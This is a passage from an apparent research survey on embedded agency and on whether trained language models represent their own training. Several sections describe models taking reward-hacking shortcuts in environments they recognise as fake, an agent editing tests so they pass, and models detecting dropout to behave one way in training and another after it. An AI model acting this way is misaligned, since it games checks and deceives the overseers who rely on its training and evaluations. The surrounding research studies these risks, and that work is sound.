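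The double bar expresses the dualism. Actions appear only to its right, as inputs, so no hypothesis gives a probability for what the agent will do. Taking the maximum over later actions also assumes that the agent will still choose by the same formula. AIXI can learn that its movements would have no effect after a fall. It can also represent an interaction that ends, because the probabilities in a hypothesis may add up to less than 1. But it has no hypothesis in which a drug changes how it chooses while the interaction continues. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI's policy is fixed and nothing in the environment overwrites it.

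AIXI's choices are also harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers, so none of those worlds contains a working AIXI.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct repair is to predict the actions too. In the version that Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, each hypothesis gives a probability for the whole history a₁e₁a₂e₂…, and a universal mixture ξ_U combines them. The agent still needs the probability of a percept given an action, which it gets by dividing:

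ξ_U(eₜ | history, aₜ) = ξ_U(history, aₜ, eₜ) / ξ_U(history, aₜ)

The rest of the decision rule stays the same, but the agent's own action now counts as evidence. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, the agent goes left with probability 0.9 and receives a reward of 1 whatever it does. Under the second, it goes left with probability 0.1 and receives nothing whatever it does. Going left raises the weight of the first hypothesis to 0.9, and going right lowers it to 0.1, so the expected reward is 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right. Evidential decision theory recommends going left because it rates an action by the reward expected given that the agent takes it. Causal decision theory counts only an action's effects, so it rates the two actions equally, since the choice doesn't affect the reward under either hypothesis.

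Most researchers had assumed without proof that this approach fails. Wyeth and Hutter's results, partly adapted from earlier work on predicting selected bits of a sequence, are more mixed:

- **Theorem 6.** There is an infinite series of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before it, and yet ξ_U never settles on predicting the repeats. Again and again, its probability for the correct bit drops below some fixed level under 1.
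- **Theorem 7.** The same happens to an agent in about the simplest possible environment, which returns each action (0 or 1) as the reward. For some series of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's mixture gives to the rewards so far sinks towards 0.
- **Theorem 8.** Joint AIXI's mixture therefore does not dominate AIXI's, meaning that its probabilities can fall below any fixed fraction of AIXI's. AIXI has the copying environment among its hypotheses, so it always gives these rewards at least some fixed positive probability.
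- **Conjecture 9.** AIXI's mixture probably does not dominate joint AIXI's either.
- **Theorem 10.** If the predictor rescales its probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns every bit that a computable rule determines from the bits before it, however strange the rest of the series is.
- **Theorem 11.** With this rescaling, joint AIXI's predictor learns any deterministic environment among AIXI's hypotheses, whatever actions the agent takes, as long as the interaction never ends.

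Theorems 6 and 10 together show that the original predictor falls short because it never rules out the possibility that the series stops. The missing probability corresponds to that possibility and can't be on the wrong bit, because the rescaled predictor learns the repeats.

The negative results are weaker than they may look, because they assume an adversary picks the actions. No program can generate the series in Theorem 6, and joint AIXI, which picks its own actions, may never produce one like it. It is an open problem whether joint AIXI behaves well in reasonable environments. The positive result covers only deterministic environments, and Wyeth and Hutter think it is unlikely to extend to random ones.

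Joint AIXI is also only partly embedded. Its hypotheses can describe a world that dictates the agent's next action, but when it plans, it ignores their predictions about its later actions and again assumes it will take the best ones. Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence (2012) embeds the agent much more fully. In its most extreme version, the agent is only a set of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the world. Wyeth and Hutter grant that this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

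### Environments that can rewrite the agent

Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, a master's thesis, starts from ordinary reinforcement learning instead of an ideal agent. An agent here has a set of sensors, a set of actions and a "brain", which is its learning algorithm together with its parameters and memory. At each step:

1. The sensors report on the state of the world, and possibly on rewards and other agents.
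2. The brain takes in the reports and the reward, and returns an action and an updated brain.
3. The transition function takes the state, all the agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents. An agent may have gained a sensor, lost an action, had its brain altered or disappeared.

Everything that affects the next step is now an input to the transition function, so the whole system, including the learning, is a Markov chain. There are no episodes, because Miles regards permanent consequences as perhaps the most important feature of real decision problems.

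His main example is a 10-by-10 grid with walls, a goal and a cell that contains whisky. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and returns the agent to its starting cell. The agent learns by Q-learning and takes a random action with probability ε. If it steps on the whisky, ε rises to 0.9 and stays there. In other researchers' earlier version of the problem, the effect wore off each time the agent reached the goal.

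If random moves are equally likely in all directions, they cancel out on average, and the agent advances towards the goal by about 1 − ε cells per step on open ground. A sober agent, for which Miles sets ε to 0.05, advances about 0.95 cells per step. After the whisky, it advances about 0.1 cells per step, so it receives rewards roughly a tenth as often.

Q-learning has no means of learning to avoid this. When the agent steps onto the whisky, the target for that move is

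0 + 0.99 × (the value of the best action from the whisky cell)

That value assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step, so it is the same whether ε is 0.05 or 0.9. The estimates therefore don't reflect the harm from drinking. Even an algorithm that did measure the harm would do so too late, because the effect of the first sip lasts for the rest of the run.

When Miles added a coffee cell that resets ε to 0.05, Q-learning recovered. He reports that it learned to drink the coffee and avoid the whisky, because whisky leaves the table of values intact. But the formula above gives the coffee no value either, which suggests that the recovery was at least partly accidental. A drunk agent wanders until it happens to reach the coffee, then mostly keeps to its usual route. When Miles also added soap, which erases the table, Q-learning earned little.

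In Miles's own algorithm, just-copy-it, an agent tests changes to itself on a simplified clone. When a sensor indicates that a neighbouring cell would modify the agent, the agent creates a clone, sends it there and watches its rewards for a fixed period. It then deletes the clone and accepts the change only if the clone's average reward was higher than the original's had been. This usually worked, for both soap and whisky. In one run, the clone happened to do well after drinking the whisky, so the agent drank it too. Agents also rejected a camera that let them see further, because the larger table of values could not converge within the trial period. Just-copy-it depends on sensors and cloning actions that the designer supplies, so the comparison with plain Q-learning mostly shows that the model can express such a solution.

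Miles keeps the reward outside the world, and each agent receives it through a channel that nothing in the environment can alter. This reverses REALab, where the environment could alter the reward but not the learner. He also warns that the model is too permissive. If two agents' sensors each report the other's output, neither output is defined. He suggests limiting the computing resources of brains and sensors to rule out such cases.

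### The agent as a patch of the world's state

In Miles's model, designers list which changes to the agent are possible. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* instead derives the agent from the world's dynamics. It assumes an environment that can run any program and in which every cell follows the same local rule, as in Conway's Game of Life. There, each square of an infinite grid is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns in the grid can work as a computer, so in principle they can implement a neural network.

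An embedded agent is then a finite automaton that occupies some of the cells. One group of cells holds its input x, another its output y, and a third its internal state θ, which corresponds to a network's weights. At each step

y = π(x; θ) and θ′ = u(x; θ)

where u is the learning rule. The world's ordinary dynamics carry out both π and u. If only the input cells can influence θ from outside, the paper proves, the automaton is equivalent to a standard agent in a partially observable MDP. In this model, then, the Cartesian boundary is a condition that a patch of cells may or may not meet. An anvil that hits the cells of θ directly would break it.

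Since the agent fills a finite part of an unlimited world, the world is always larger than the agent, however much the agent grows. The paper connects this to the "big world hypothesis", according to which an agent that can't store a complete solution should keep adapting. To measure adaptation, it defines *interactivity*. Let K(future) be the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's next T inputs and outputs, and K(future | past) the length when the program also receives the record so far. Then

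interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past)

An agent that always does the same thing scores close to 0, because a short program describes its future. An agent that chooses by coin flips also scores close to 0, because the past doesn't help predict the flips. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but follows from what came before.

The paper claims, in what it calls speculation, that this measures a capability for adaptation, but an agent can score highly by reciting from memory. If an agent repeats a list of 1,000 coin flips that it made earlier, its future takes about 1,000 bits to describe without the list and only a few with it, so the agent scores nearly 1,000.

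The first of the paper's two main theorems gives upper and lower bounds on an agent's highest possible interactivity, both of which grow with the agent's capacity. The proof of the upper bound treats the whole record as the agent's output, although part of it is input. A tiny automaton that received the same million random bits twice would appear to score about a million without storing any of them, so the upper bound seems to need a restriction on the inputs.

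The other theorem uses a practical version of the measure, because no program can calculate K in general. The agent has a predictor of its own future inputs and outputs. Its score is the squared error that a frozen copy of the predictor would make over the next few steps, minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. According to the theorem, an agent maximising this score does worse if it stops learning. That is close to true by definition, since a predictor that has stopped learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy, so the score is 0.

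In the experiments, the agent observes only its own actions, each a list of 1,000 numbers. The program repeatedly simulates ten actions, compares the two copies' errors, and adjusts the policy to increase the difference. The agent then takes one action, and the predictor learns from it. Policies built from purely linear layers sustained their interactivity by producing slowly shifting waves, which a linear predictor can follow as long as it keeps learning. Extra width helped a little and extra depth a lot. Ordinary nonlinear networks collapsed into unpredictable output. The cause may be partly technical, since differentiating through ten steps of a four-layer network is like training a 40-layer one.

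These experiments test the objective but not the embedding. The networks ran in a normal training program rather than being built out of Game of Life cells, and their actions could not affect the optimizer.

### Learning that never finishes

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) gives a general definition of problems in which the best agents never stop learning. It starts from a chosen set of basic behaviours, such as all policies that never change, and treats every agent as searching through that set. An agent stops learning when it settles on one member for good. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if none of the best available agents ever settles.

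If a row of slot machines has fixed odds, the best agent eventually plays one machine forever, so the problem isn't continual. If the odds keep drifting, the best agent keeps switching, so the problem is continual. Whether a problem is continual also depends on which policies are in the set. If the odds follow a known daily timetable and the set includes policies that read a clock, an agent can settle on one of those.

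Abel and colleagues keep the usual Cartesian boundary. Their definition classifies problems but does not explain why an agent would need to keep learning. *The World Is Bigger!* offers one explanation, that the agent is smaller than the world containing it. Its proof doesn't quite establish this, because the need to keep learning comes from the interactivity objective. An embedded agent with an easier goal, such as staying on one square, could settle on a fixed behaviour and do just as well.

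### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, return to the mixture over whole histories and ask what it implies when agents meet others like themselves. They call each hypothesis a universe because it describes both the agent and its surroundings. The agent gets an environment model, ρ(eₜ | history, aₜ), and a self-model, ρ(aₜ | history), from their mixture ρ. An earlier design, Self-AIXI, also predicted its own actions, but it kept its beliefs about itself and its environment separate, so observing which actions it took did not change its beliefs about the environment.

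The difference matters in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy. In their version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator 0. Let c be the agent's probability that the other player cooperates, given that the agent itself cooperates, and let d be the same probability given that the agent defects. The expected payoffs are

- for cooperating, 2c;
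- for defecting, 3d + (1 − d) = 1 + 2d.

Cooperating is better when c − d is more than 1/2. An ordinary agent treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, so c equals d and defecting is always better by 1. If the agent is certain it faces a copy, c is 1 and d is 0, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, and it cooperates. If it assigns probability s to facing a copy and the rest to facing an independent player, c − d equals s, so it cooperates when s is more than 1/2. In self-play, by contrast, the trainer held the copy's policy fixed and the network learned to defect.

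Joint prediction alone doesn't produce this result. The prior probabilities also have to link the agent's policy to its environment. If the prior for each universe is just the prior for the policy times the prior for the environment, the paper proves, the agent behaves exactly like an ordinary one. The paper measures the link by

S = log [ w(policy and environment together) / ( w(policy) · w(environment) ) ]

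Suppose there are only two possibilities, each with probability 1/2: both players always cooperate, or both always defect. If their choices were independent, each combination would have probability 1/4, so S is log₂((1/2)/(1/4)), or one bit. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favouring short descriptions always contains some link of this kind on average. The intuition is that a world with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a world with two different programs.

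The agent must also reason evidentially. Under a causal rule, which updates on percepts but not on the agent's own choice, c and d would be equal again. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule because it allows new ways to cooperate and because current machine learning models estimate ordinary conditional probabilities. A causal decision theorist would object that defecting still earns 1 more whatever the copy does, and the mathematics is consistent with both views.

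Their convergence theorem needs two assumptions. The mixture must give every possible history nonzero probability, so that it has a prediction for every action. It must also contain a "grain of truth", meaning its probabilities never fall below some fixed fraction of those in the true universe, which includes the agent. The agent's predictions of percepts and of its own actions then converge to the true probabilities. In repeated games, such agents come close to what the paper calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs. These include beliefs about how the other agents' choices correlate with its own.

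The qualification "subjective" matters because the predictions converge only along the path the agents actually take. An agent that always cooperates learns c but never observes what follows a defection, so it can keep believing that d is low even if that is false.

The grain of truth is hard to achieve because AIXI lies outside its own class of hypotheses. Adding it to the class would change the mixture and therefore the agent's best policy, and the new policy would again lie outside the class. One solution is a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Meulemans and colleagues extend this approach to embedded agents. They also prove that an alternative exists, a universal predictor whose hypotheses include programs that use the predictor.

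They also describe agents that use the self-model to plan. The full version of their agent assumes, like AIXI, that it will take the best action at every later step. A simpler version, the one-step planner, picks the action with the best expected outcome, assuming it will afterwards behave as its self-model predicts. If the planner has been improving, its self-model predicts further improvement, so it can value actions for what it will learn from them. It should also be able to account for the harm done by Miles's whisky. Once the self-model has learned that whisky leads to erratic moves, the planner predicts lower rewards after a sip, whereas a planner that assumes it will always take the best action predicts no such drop.

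### What each proposal brings inside

| Proposal | Brought into the world | Left outside | Can it be computed? | Tests in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | The agent's actions | The decision rule | No | None, only proofs |
| Miles's embedded agents | Weights, learning rule, sensors and actions | The reward function | Yes, if the sensors are well defined | Q-learning in small simulations |
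| *The World Is Bigger!* | Weights and learning rule | Nothing in theory, all training code in the experiments | The exact measure no, the approximation yes | Networks up to four layers deep |
| Embedded universal agents | The agent's actions and how it learns | Nothing, given a grain of truth | No | None, only proofs |

These proposals bring the weight update inside the environment more often than the other three operations. In the two AIXI variants, the reward is part of the percept, so a hypothesis can describe a world in which someone tampers with it, but the agent still maximises whatever reward it receives. None of the four proposals has episode resets, since each gives the agent a single continuous lifetime, and none has checkpoints. Miles's clones come closest to checkpoints, but just-copy-it uses them to test a change in advance and can't restore an earlier version of the agent after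 a bad change.

The "no" entries in the table differ in degree. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can approach the right answers through successive guesses but cannot determine when it has reached them. Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI underrated because it uses such an oracle. The approach still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would handle an agent that improves its own program.

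None of the four papers trains a large model. Language models already resemble the joint predictors in one respect, because pre-training teaches them to continue transcripts that contain both actions and their results. Meulemans and colleagues note that developers then typically use this predictor only as the starting point for a policy. In the sandbox pipelines, for example, the mask prevents policy training from directly improving the model's predictions of what the environment will return.

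## Whether dualistic training limits what a policy represents about itself

Nobody builds a self-model into a policy trained with PPO or GRPO. Whatever the policy represents about itself has to come from its training data or from an earlier stage of training. A short argument suggests that much of it will never be learned:

1. Reinforcement learning strengthens a representation only if it helps the policy earn credited return.
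2. Facts about the policy's weights, hardware and updates make no difference to its credited return.
3. Therefore, reinforcement learning does not select for a model of those facts.

The conclusion is only that training does not teach this kind of self-model. The claims that training prevents such a self-model, or leaves one inaccurate, are separate and need different evidence.

### The two premises

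Premise 1 is too strong, because training also strengthens features that merely accompany rewarded behaviour. Suppose a policy takes the right action with probability σ(u + vz), where σ is the logistic function, u and v are weights, and z is an input that equals 1 during training and 0 after deployment. The right action is the same in both settings, so the policy gets no reward for telling them apart. But because z is always 1 during training, u and v receive equal gradients and grow together. If both start at 0 and training stops when u + v = 4, the policy takes the right action 98 percent of the time in training. After deployment, only u = 2 contributes and the rate falls to 88 percent, so the policy's behaviour now depends on whether it is in training.

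The premise also applies to only one stage of a language model's training. Before any reinforcement learning, the model learns to predict text, so it benefits from representing anything that improves its predictions. The text includes manuals for graphics processors, papers on gradient descent and discussions of how companies test their models.

How far premise 2 holds depends on the pipeline and on which fact about the policy is in question. Composer got more reward by detecting signs that it would fail a task. A model in SEAL could write more useful self-edits if it represented which facts it lacked. If DeepSeek's framework gives a crashed rollout a reward of 0, an agent gets more reward if it represents which commands crash its machine. But representing where its weights are stored or when the next update will come does not increase a policy's reward in any of the pipelines described so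 far.

A policy can get more reward if it knows that an environment is a training environment. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Cassano says that the model behaves differently in reinforcement learning than in production, and that when it takes an environment to be fake, it tries tricks that earn more reward there. He gives no measurements, but a simple example shows how the incentive could arise. Suppose half the training environments are crude simulations in which a shortcut earns 1, the other half are realistic ones in which it earns 0, and honest work earns 0.6 in both. A policy that can't tell them apart does best by always working honestly, which averages 0.6. One that can tell them apart can take the shortcut only in the simulations and average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so training selects for recognising the simulations. If the shortcut worked in every training environment, the policy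 could always take it, and recognition would not increase its reward.

### What success at many goals requires

Premise 2 concerns what a policy can ignore and still perform well. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove what a capable policy must encode. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Every state is reachable from every other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success is assumed to be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

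Anyone who can question such a policy can then reconstruct the environment's transition probabilities. Each estimate P̂ of a true probability P has an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method gives an agent either-or goals. Suppose an investigator wants to know how often pushing a certain door opens it. The agent can succeed by starting with action a and having the door open at most k times in the next 100 pushes, or by starting with action b and having it open more than k times. Its first action shows which outcome its policy treats as more likely. As the investigator raises k, the agent switches from b to a. If it switches at about k = 30, the door opens roughly 30 percent of the time.

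With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is about 0.07 for a transition with probability 0.3 and about 0.005 for one with probability 0.001. The second bound is about five times the probability itself, so the policy could treat that transition as impossible. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited horizons or some failures need not learn rare transitions. Hardware faults are usually rare, so a policy could meet the theorem's conditions without representing these faults, even if its environment contained them.

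The theorem requires competence at every goal up to the given length, which real agents rarely have. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them, but the average error of the reconstructed model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n.

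A second theorem covers agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Even if such an agent is optimal, no procedure can even roughly recover the transition probabilities from its policy. The policy may show which action is more likely to work, but not how likely that action is to work.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that see only part of the state. Oddly, the second extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is because the goals refer to the real states. An optimal agent has to choose the more likely goal at the first step, so its policy must reflect the real probabilities, even if it then moves at random and never learns whether it succeeded. Cifuentes points out that if the goals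 refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world.

These theorems apply only to the states that the designer lists. The office robot's states are high and low battery, so its success at every goal about batteries and cans does not show whether it models the memory chip that holds its policy. Adding the weights θ to the list would not straightforwardly extend the theorem to cover them. An agent whose weights have been erased generally cannot restore them, so some states would no longer be reachable from others. The proof also relies on querying one fixed policy, and changing θ would replace that policy. The theorem therefore does not show whether a policy can or does model its own weights.

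### Self-models that training did not reward

Training through a dualistic interface does not by itself restrict a policy to dualistic hypotheses. AIXI cannot learn that something might overwrite its decision rule, because none of its hypotheses describes such an event. A neural network has no fixed list of hypotheses, so it can represent its training process, at least roughly, if its data contain evidence of that process. The interface still limits what evidence the network receives and what training gives it credit for. A Breakout policy receives frames that contain no trace of the optimizer, while a language model is trained on text about optimizers and may find clocks, logs and test files in its sandbox.

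Experiments show that fine-tuned models can describe their trained behaviour without being trained or rewarded for describing themselves. Betley and colleagues found this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025), and Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues repeated three of the experiments in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). Bozoukov and colleagues fine-tuned one model to prefer risky gambles, another to write insecure code, and others to manipulate a user into saying a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". They then asked each model about itself, for instance whether it preferred risk or safety. They classified an answer as self-aware if it matched the trained behaviour, and the table gives the share of answers that did.

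| What they changed | Risky gambles | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in all layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| A minimal set of weights in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| No weights, one fixed vector added to the activations | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

These models began taking risks or writing insecure code only after pre-training, so they cannot have learned from pre-training text that they have these habits. That text did supply the words and concepts for describing them. The results are therefore good evidence against the claim that training prevents self-models, at least for a model's own behaviour.

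They are weaker evidence that a model represents itself as such. The last row of the table suggests a simpler mechanism: one added vector makes everything to do with risk more prominent. The model would then both choose the gamble and answer "risk" when asked about its preferences, without inferring one from the other. Asking it about another person's preferences would help test this. Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the vectors for risky gambles and insecure code were almost unrelated, and that neither produced much self-description in the other setting. They suggest that the models may adopt separate "self-aware personas" instead of a unified self-awareness.

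*Looking Inward* (2024) trained language models to predict properties of their own behaviour. They did this better than other models trained on the same data, which suggests that the data alone did not supply the answers. Their predictions also adapted when their behaviour changed. Because the training rewarded self-prediction, the result shows that language models can learn it, but not that ordinary training teaches it.

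### Signs of training inside the network

Training can also leave traces in a network's own computation. Some developers use dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's activations to zero during training so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. They switch dropout off at deployment. A network that could detect dropout would therefore have a clue about whether it was in training, even if its input text contained none.

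Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested whether eight open models could detect changes to their own activations. They showed each model two sentences, applied either dropout or random noise to its activations for one of them, and asked which sentence had been perturbed. When the perturbation was strong enough, all the models answered correctly about 80 percent of the time or more, and most reached 100 percent. Over a range of strengths, the models also answered easy questions about the sentences' content correctly at least 95 percent of the time, which shows that they were not simply biased toward the perturbed sentence.

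According to their developers' documentation, none of these models underwent either perturbation in training, so the ability can't have developed because it helped a model cope with them. Olmo 3.1's developers publish checkpoints from each training stage, and in that model the ability was already above chance after pre-training and exceeded 95 percent at every later stage. The ability seems to be a by-product of learning to process text. If so, a network can represent more than its training rewards.

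No one has yet tested whether models can use this ability to recognise training. Fornasiere and colleagues perturbed only one sentence in a prompt, whereas dropout in training usually affects every token, leaving the model no unperturbed text for comparison. When they showed a model only one sentence and asked whether it had been perturbed, most models answered yes more often as the perturbation grew stronger, but three of the eight did poorly. In reinforcement learning, detecting dropout could affect a model's choices only if dropout were on while the model wrote its rollouts, and not just while the trainer recomputed probabilities.

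Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a model trained with dropout would have a direct incentive to behave differently in training. If the expected answer differs from the one the model considers best, the model can give the expected answer in training, to avoid a damaging update, and its own answer afterwards. This incentive comes from the model's preferences, not from the reward. The reward depends only on answers given in training, so a policy that always gives the expected answer scores as well as one that switches afterwards.

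### Modelling and optimising

An agent can have an accurate self-model without having goals about itself, because what an agent models and what it optimises are separate. A policy can represent in detail the server that runs it while its objective gives that server no weight. It can also have an objective about its own internal state, such as keeping a stored score high, and be wrong about where the score is stored.

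A missing self-model can also hide what an agent optimises. Suppose one coding agent aims to write working software and another aims to make the tests pass. As long as neither represents that it can edit the tests, they may behave identically. Once both learn this, the agent that aims to make the tests pass starts to edit them, and the other carries on as before. Good behaviour in an agent that lacks a model of its training may therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave with one.

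### Recognising tests

OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that the rate at which a model recognised that it was being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent during a training run focused on capabilities. OpenAI has since written that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, so it can affect behaviour.

Pre-training alone can't explain the rise, because it ended before the run began. But the run may have taught the model to recognise tests, or it may only have made the model more likely to mention tests it could already recognise. Reinforcement learning added to the self-model only in the first case.

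Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured separately whether six open models recognized tests and whether they mentioned them. Using 16 pairs of prompts, they calculated the average difference in each model's activations between being told it was talking to a real user and being told it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the resulting direction in activation space separated ordinary conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, it ranked a random conversation and a random benchmark question in the right order more than 70 percent of the time in every model. Yet when the models answered 1,000 of the benchmark's questions three times each, at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers gave no sign that the model suspected a test.

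Heidari and colleagues repeated the measurements on two sizes of Olmo 3 after each stage of training. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, improved the separation and changed the direction considerably. The later stages hardly changed the direction, but the larger model kept showing signs of suspicion more often. The rate was 0.9 percent in the base model, 3.4 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1 percent in the final reasoning model. The last stage of Olmo's training therefore affected what the model wrote more than what it represented. If the same holds for OpenAI's model, much of the increase to 20.6 percent would be a change in what it mentions.

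A base model may not need a self-model to pass Heidari and colleagues' test. Benchmark questions and casual conversations differ in style and subject, and telling genres apart helps a network predict text. It can represent that a passage is a test question without representing that the model itself is being tested.

Evidence from training itself has a similar problem. Fornasiere and colleagues quote Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes most of the long coding episodes as "grader aware" at the start of reinforcement learning. Awareness that is already common at that point must have come mostly from earlier training stages. Possible sources include text about graders, examples written by earlier models that had been through reinforcement learning, and general reasoning about what a coding task is for.

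The claim that training doesn't teach self-models is therefore hard to test for language models. It is false for a model's own habits, because fine-tuning can teach a model to describe them. Reinforcement learning can create an incentive to recognise tests and graders, but pre-training may have already taught the model to do so. Researchers could separate the two sources by removing all text about machine learning and AI evaluation from the pre-training data and then applying the usual reinforcement learning, but none of these studies did this. For weights, hardware and updates, the claim rests on the selection argument. It is most secure for a policy like the Atari player, which starts from random weights and sees only the game.

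### How accurate the self-models are

Training corrects a false belief only if the belief lowers reward. If Tab overestimates how often users will accept its suggestions, it receives less reward and the gradient adjusts the estimate. If a language model incorrectly represents how its developers save checkpoints, the error does not affect its reward and can persist. Pre-training text was also written before the model existed, so it describes earlier systems. A model that relies on this text may represent how companies usually train such models, which can differ from how its own developers trained it.

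A model's self-reports are a poor guide to how accurately it represents itself, because training shapes the reports as well as the representations. Olmo 3.1 located perturbed sentences with high accuracy, but when Fornasiere and colleagues asked it whether a single sentence had been perturbed, it rarely answered yes. They traced this to direct preference optimization, a stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. After this stage, the model was more inclined to answer no to any question without a clear answer, but it was just as sensitive to the perturbation.

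The wording of the question also affects how well a model appears to recognise noise. Fornasiere and colleagues added noise to a sentence and asked Qwen3-32B whether they had applied dropout or noise. It answered "noise" in only 4.4 percent of cases at the lowest strength and 14.5 percent at the highest, because it strongly favoured the word "dropout". When they called the perturbations "masking" and "jitter" instead, its rate of correct answers for noise reached 86.7 percent. The model would have seemed almost unable to recognise noise if they had asked only the first question.

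Heidari and colleagues found a similar gap between representation and report for tests. How strongly a model's activations represented a prompt as a test barely predicted whether the model's answer mentioned a test, and for most models a random direction predicted this about as well. When the researchers added the direction representing tests to a model's activations, its answers mentioned tests more often, so the representation can influence the report even though it doesn't usually determine it.

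Some of a model's self-reports do track changes in the model. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of how models learn to deny having experiences, cites work by Vaugrante and colleagues on models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning. These models rated themselves as more harmful, and the ratings shifted back when further training corrected their behaviour. The 2026 study also warns that a model's denial of having experiences may reflect only its training to deny them. A model's statements about its own weights or updates raise the same problem, but developers can at least compare these with their records.
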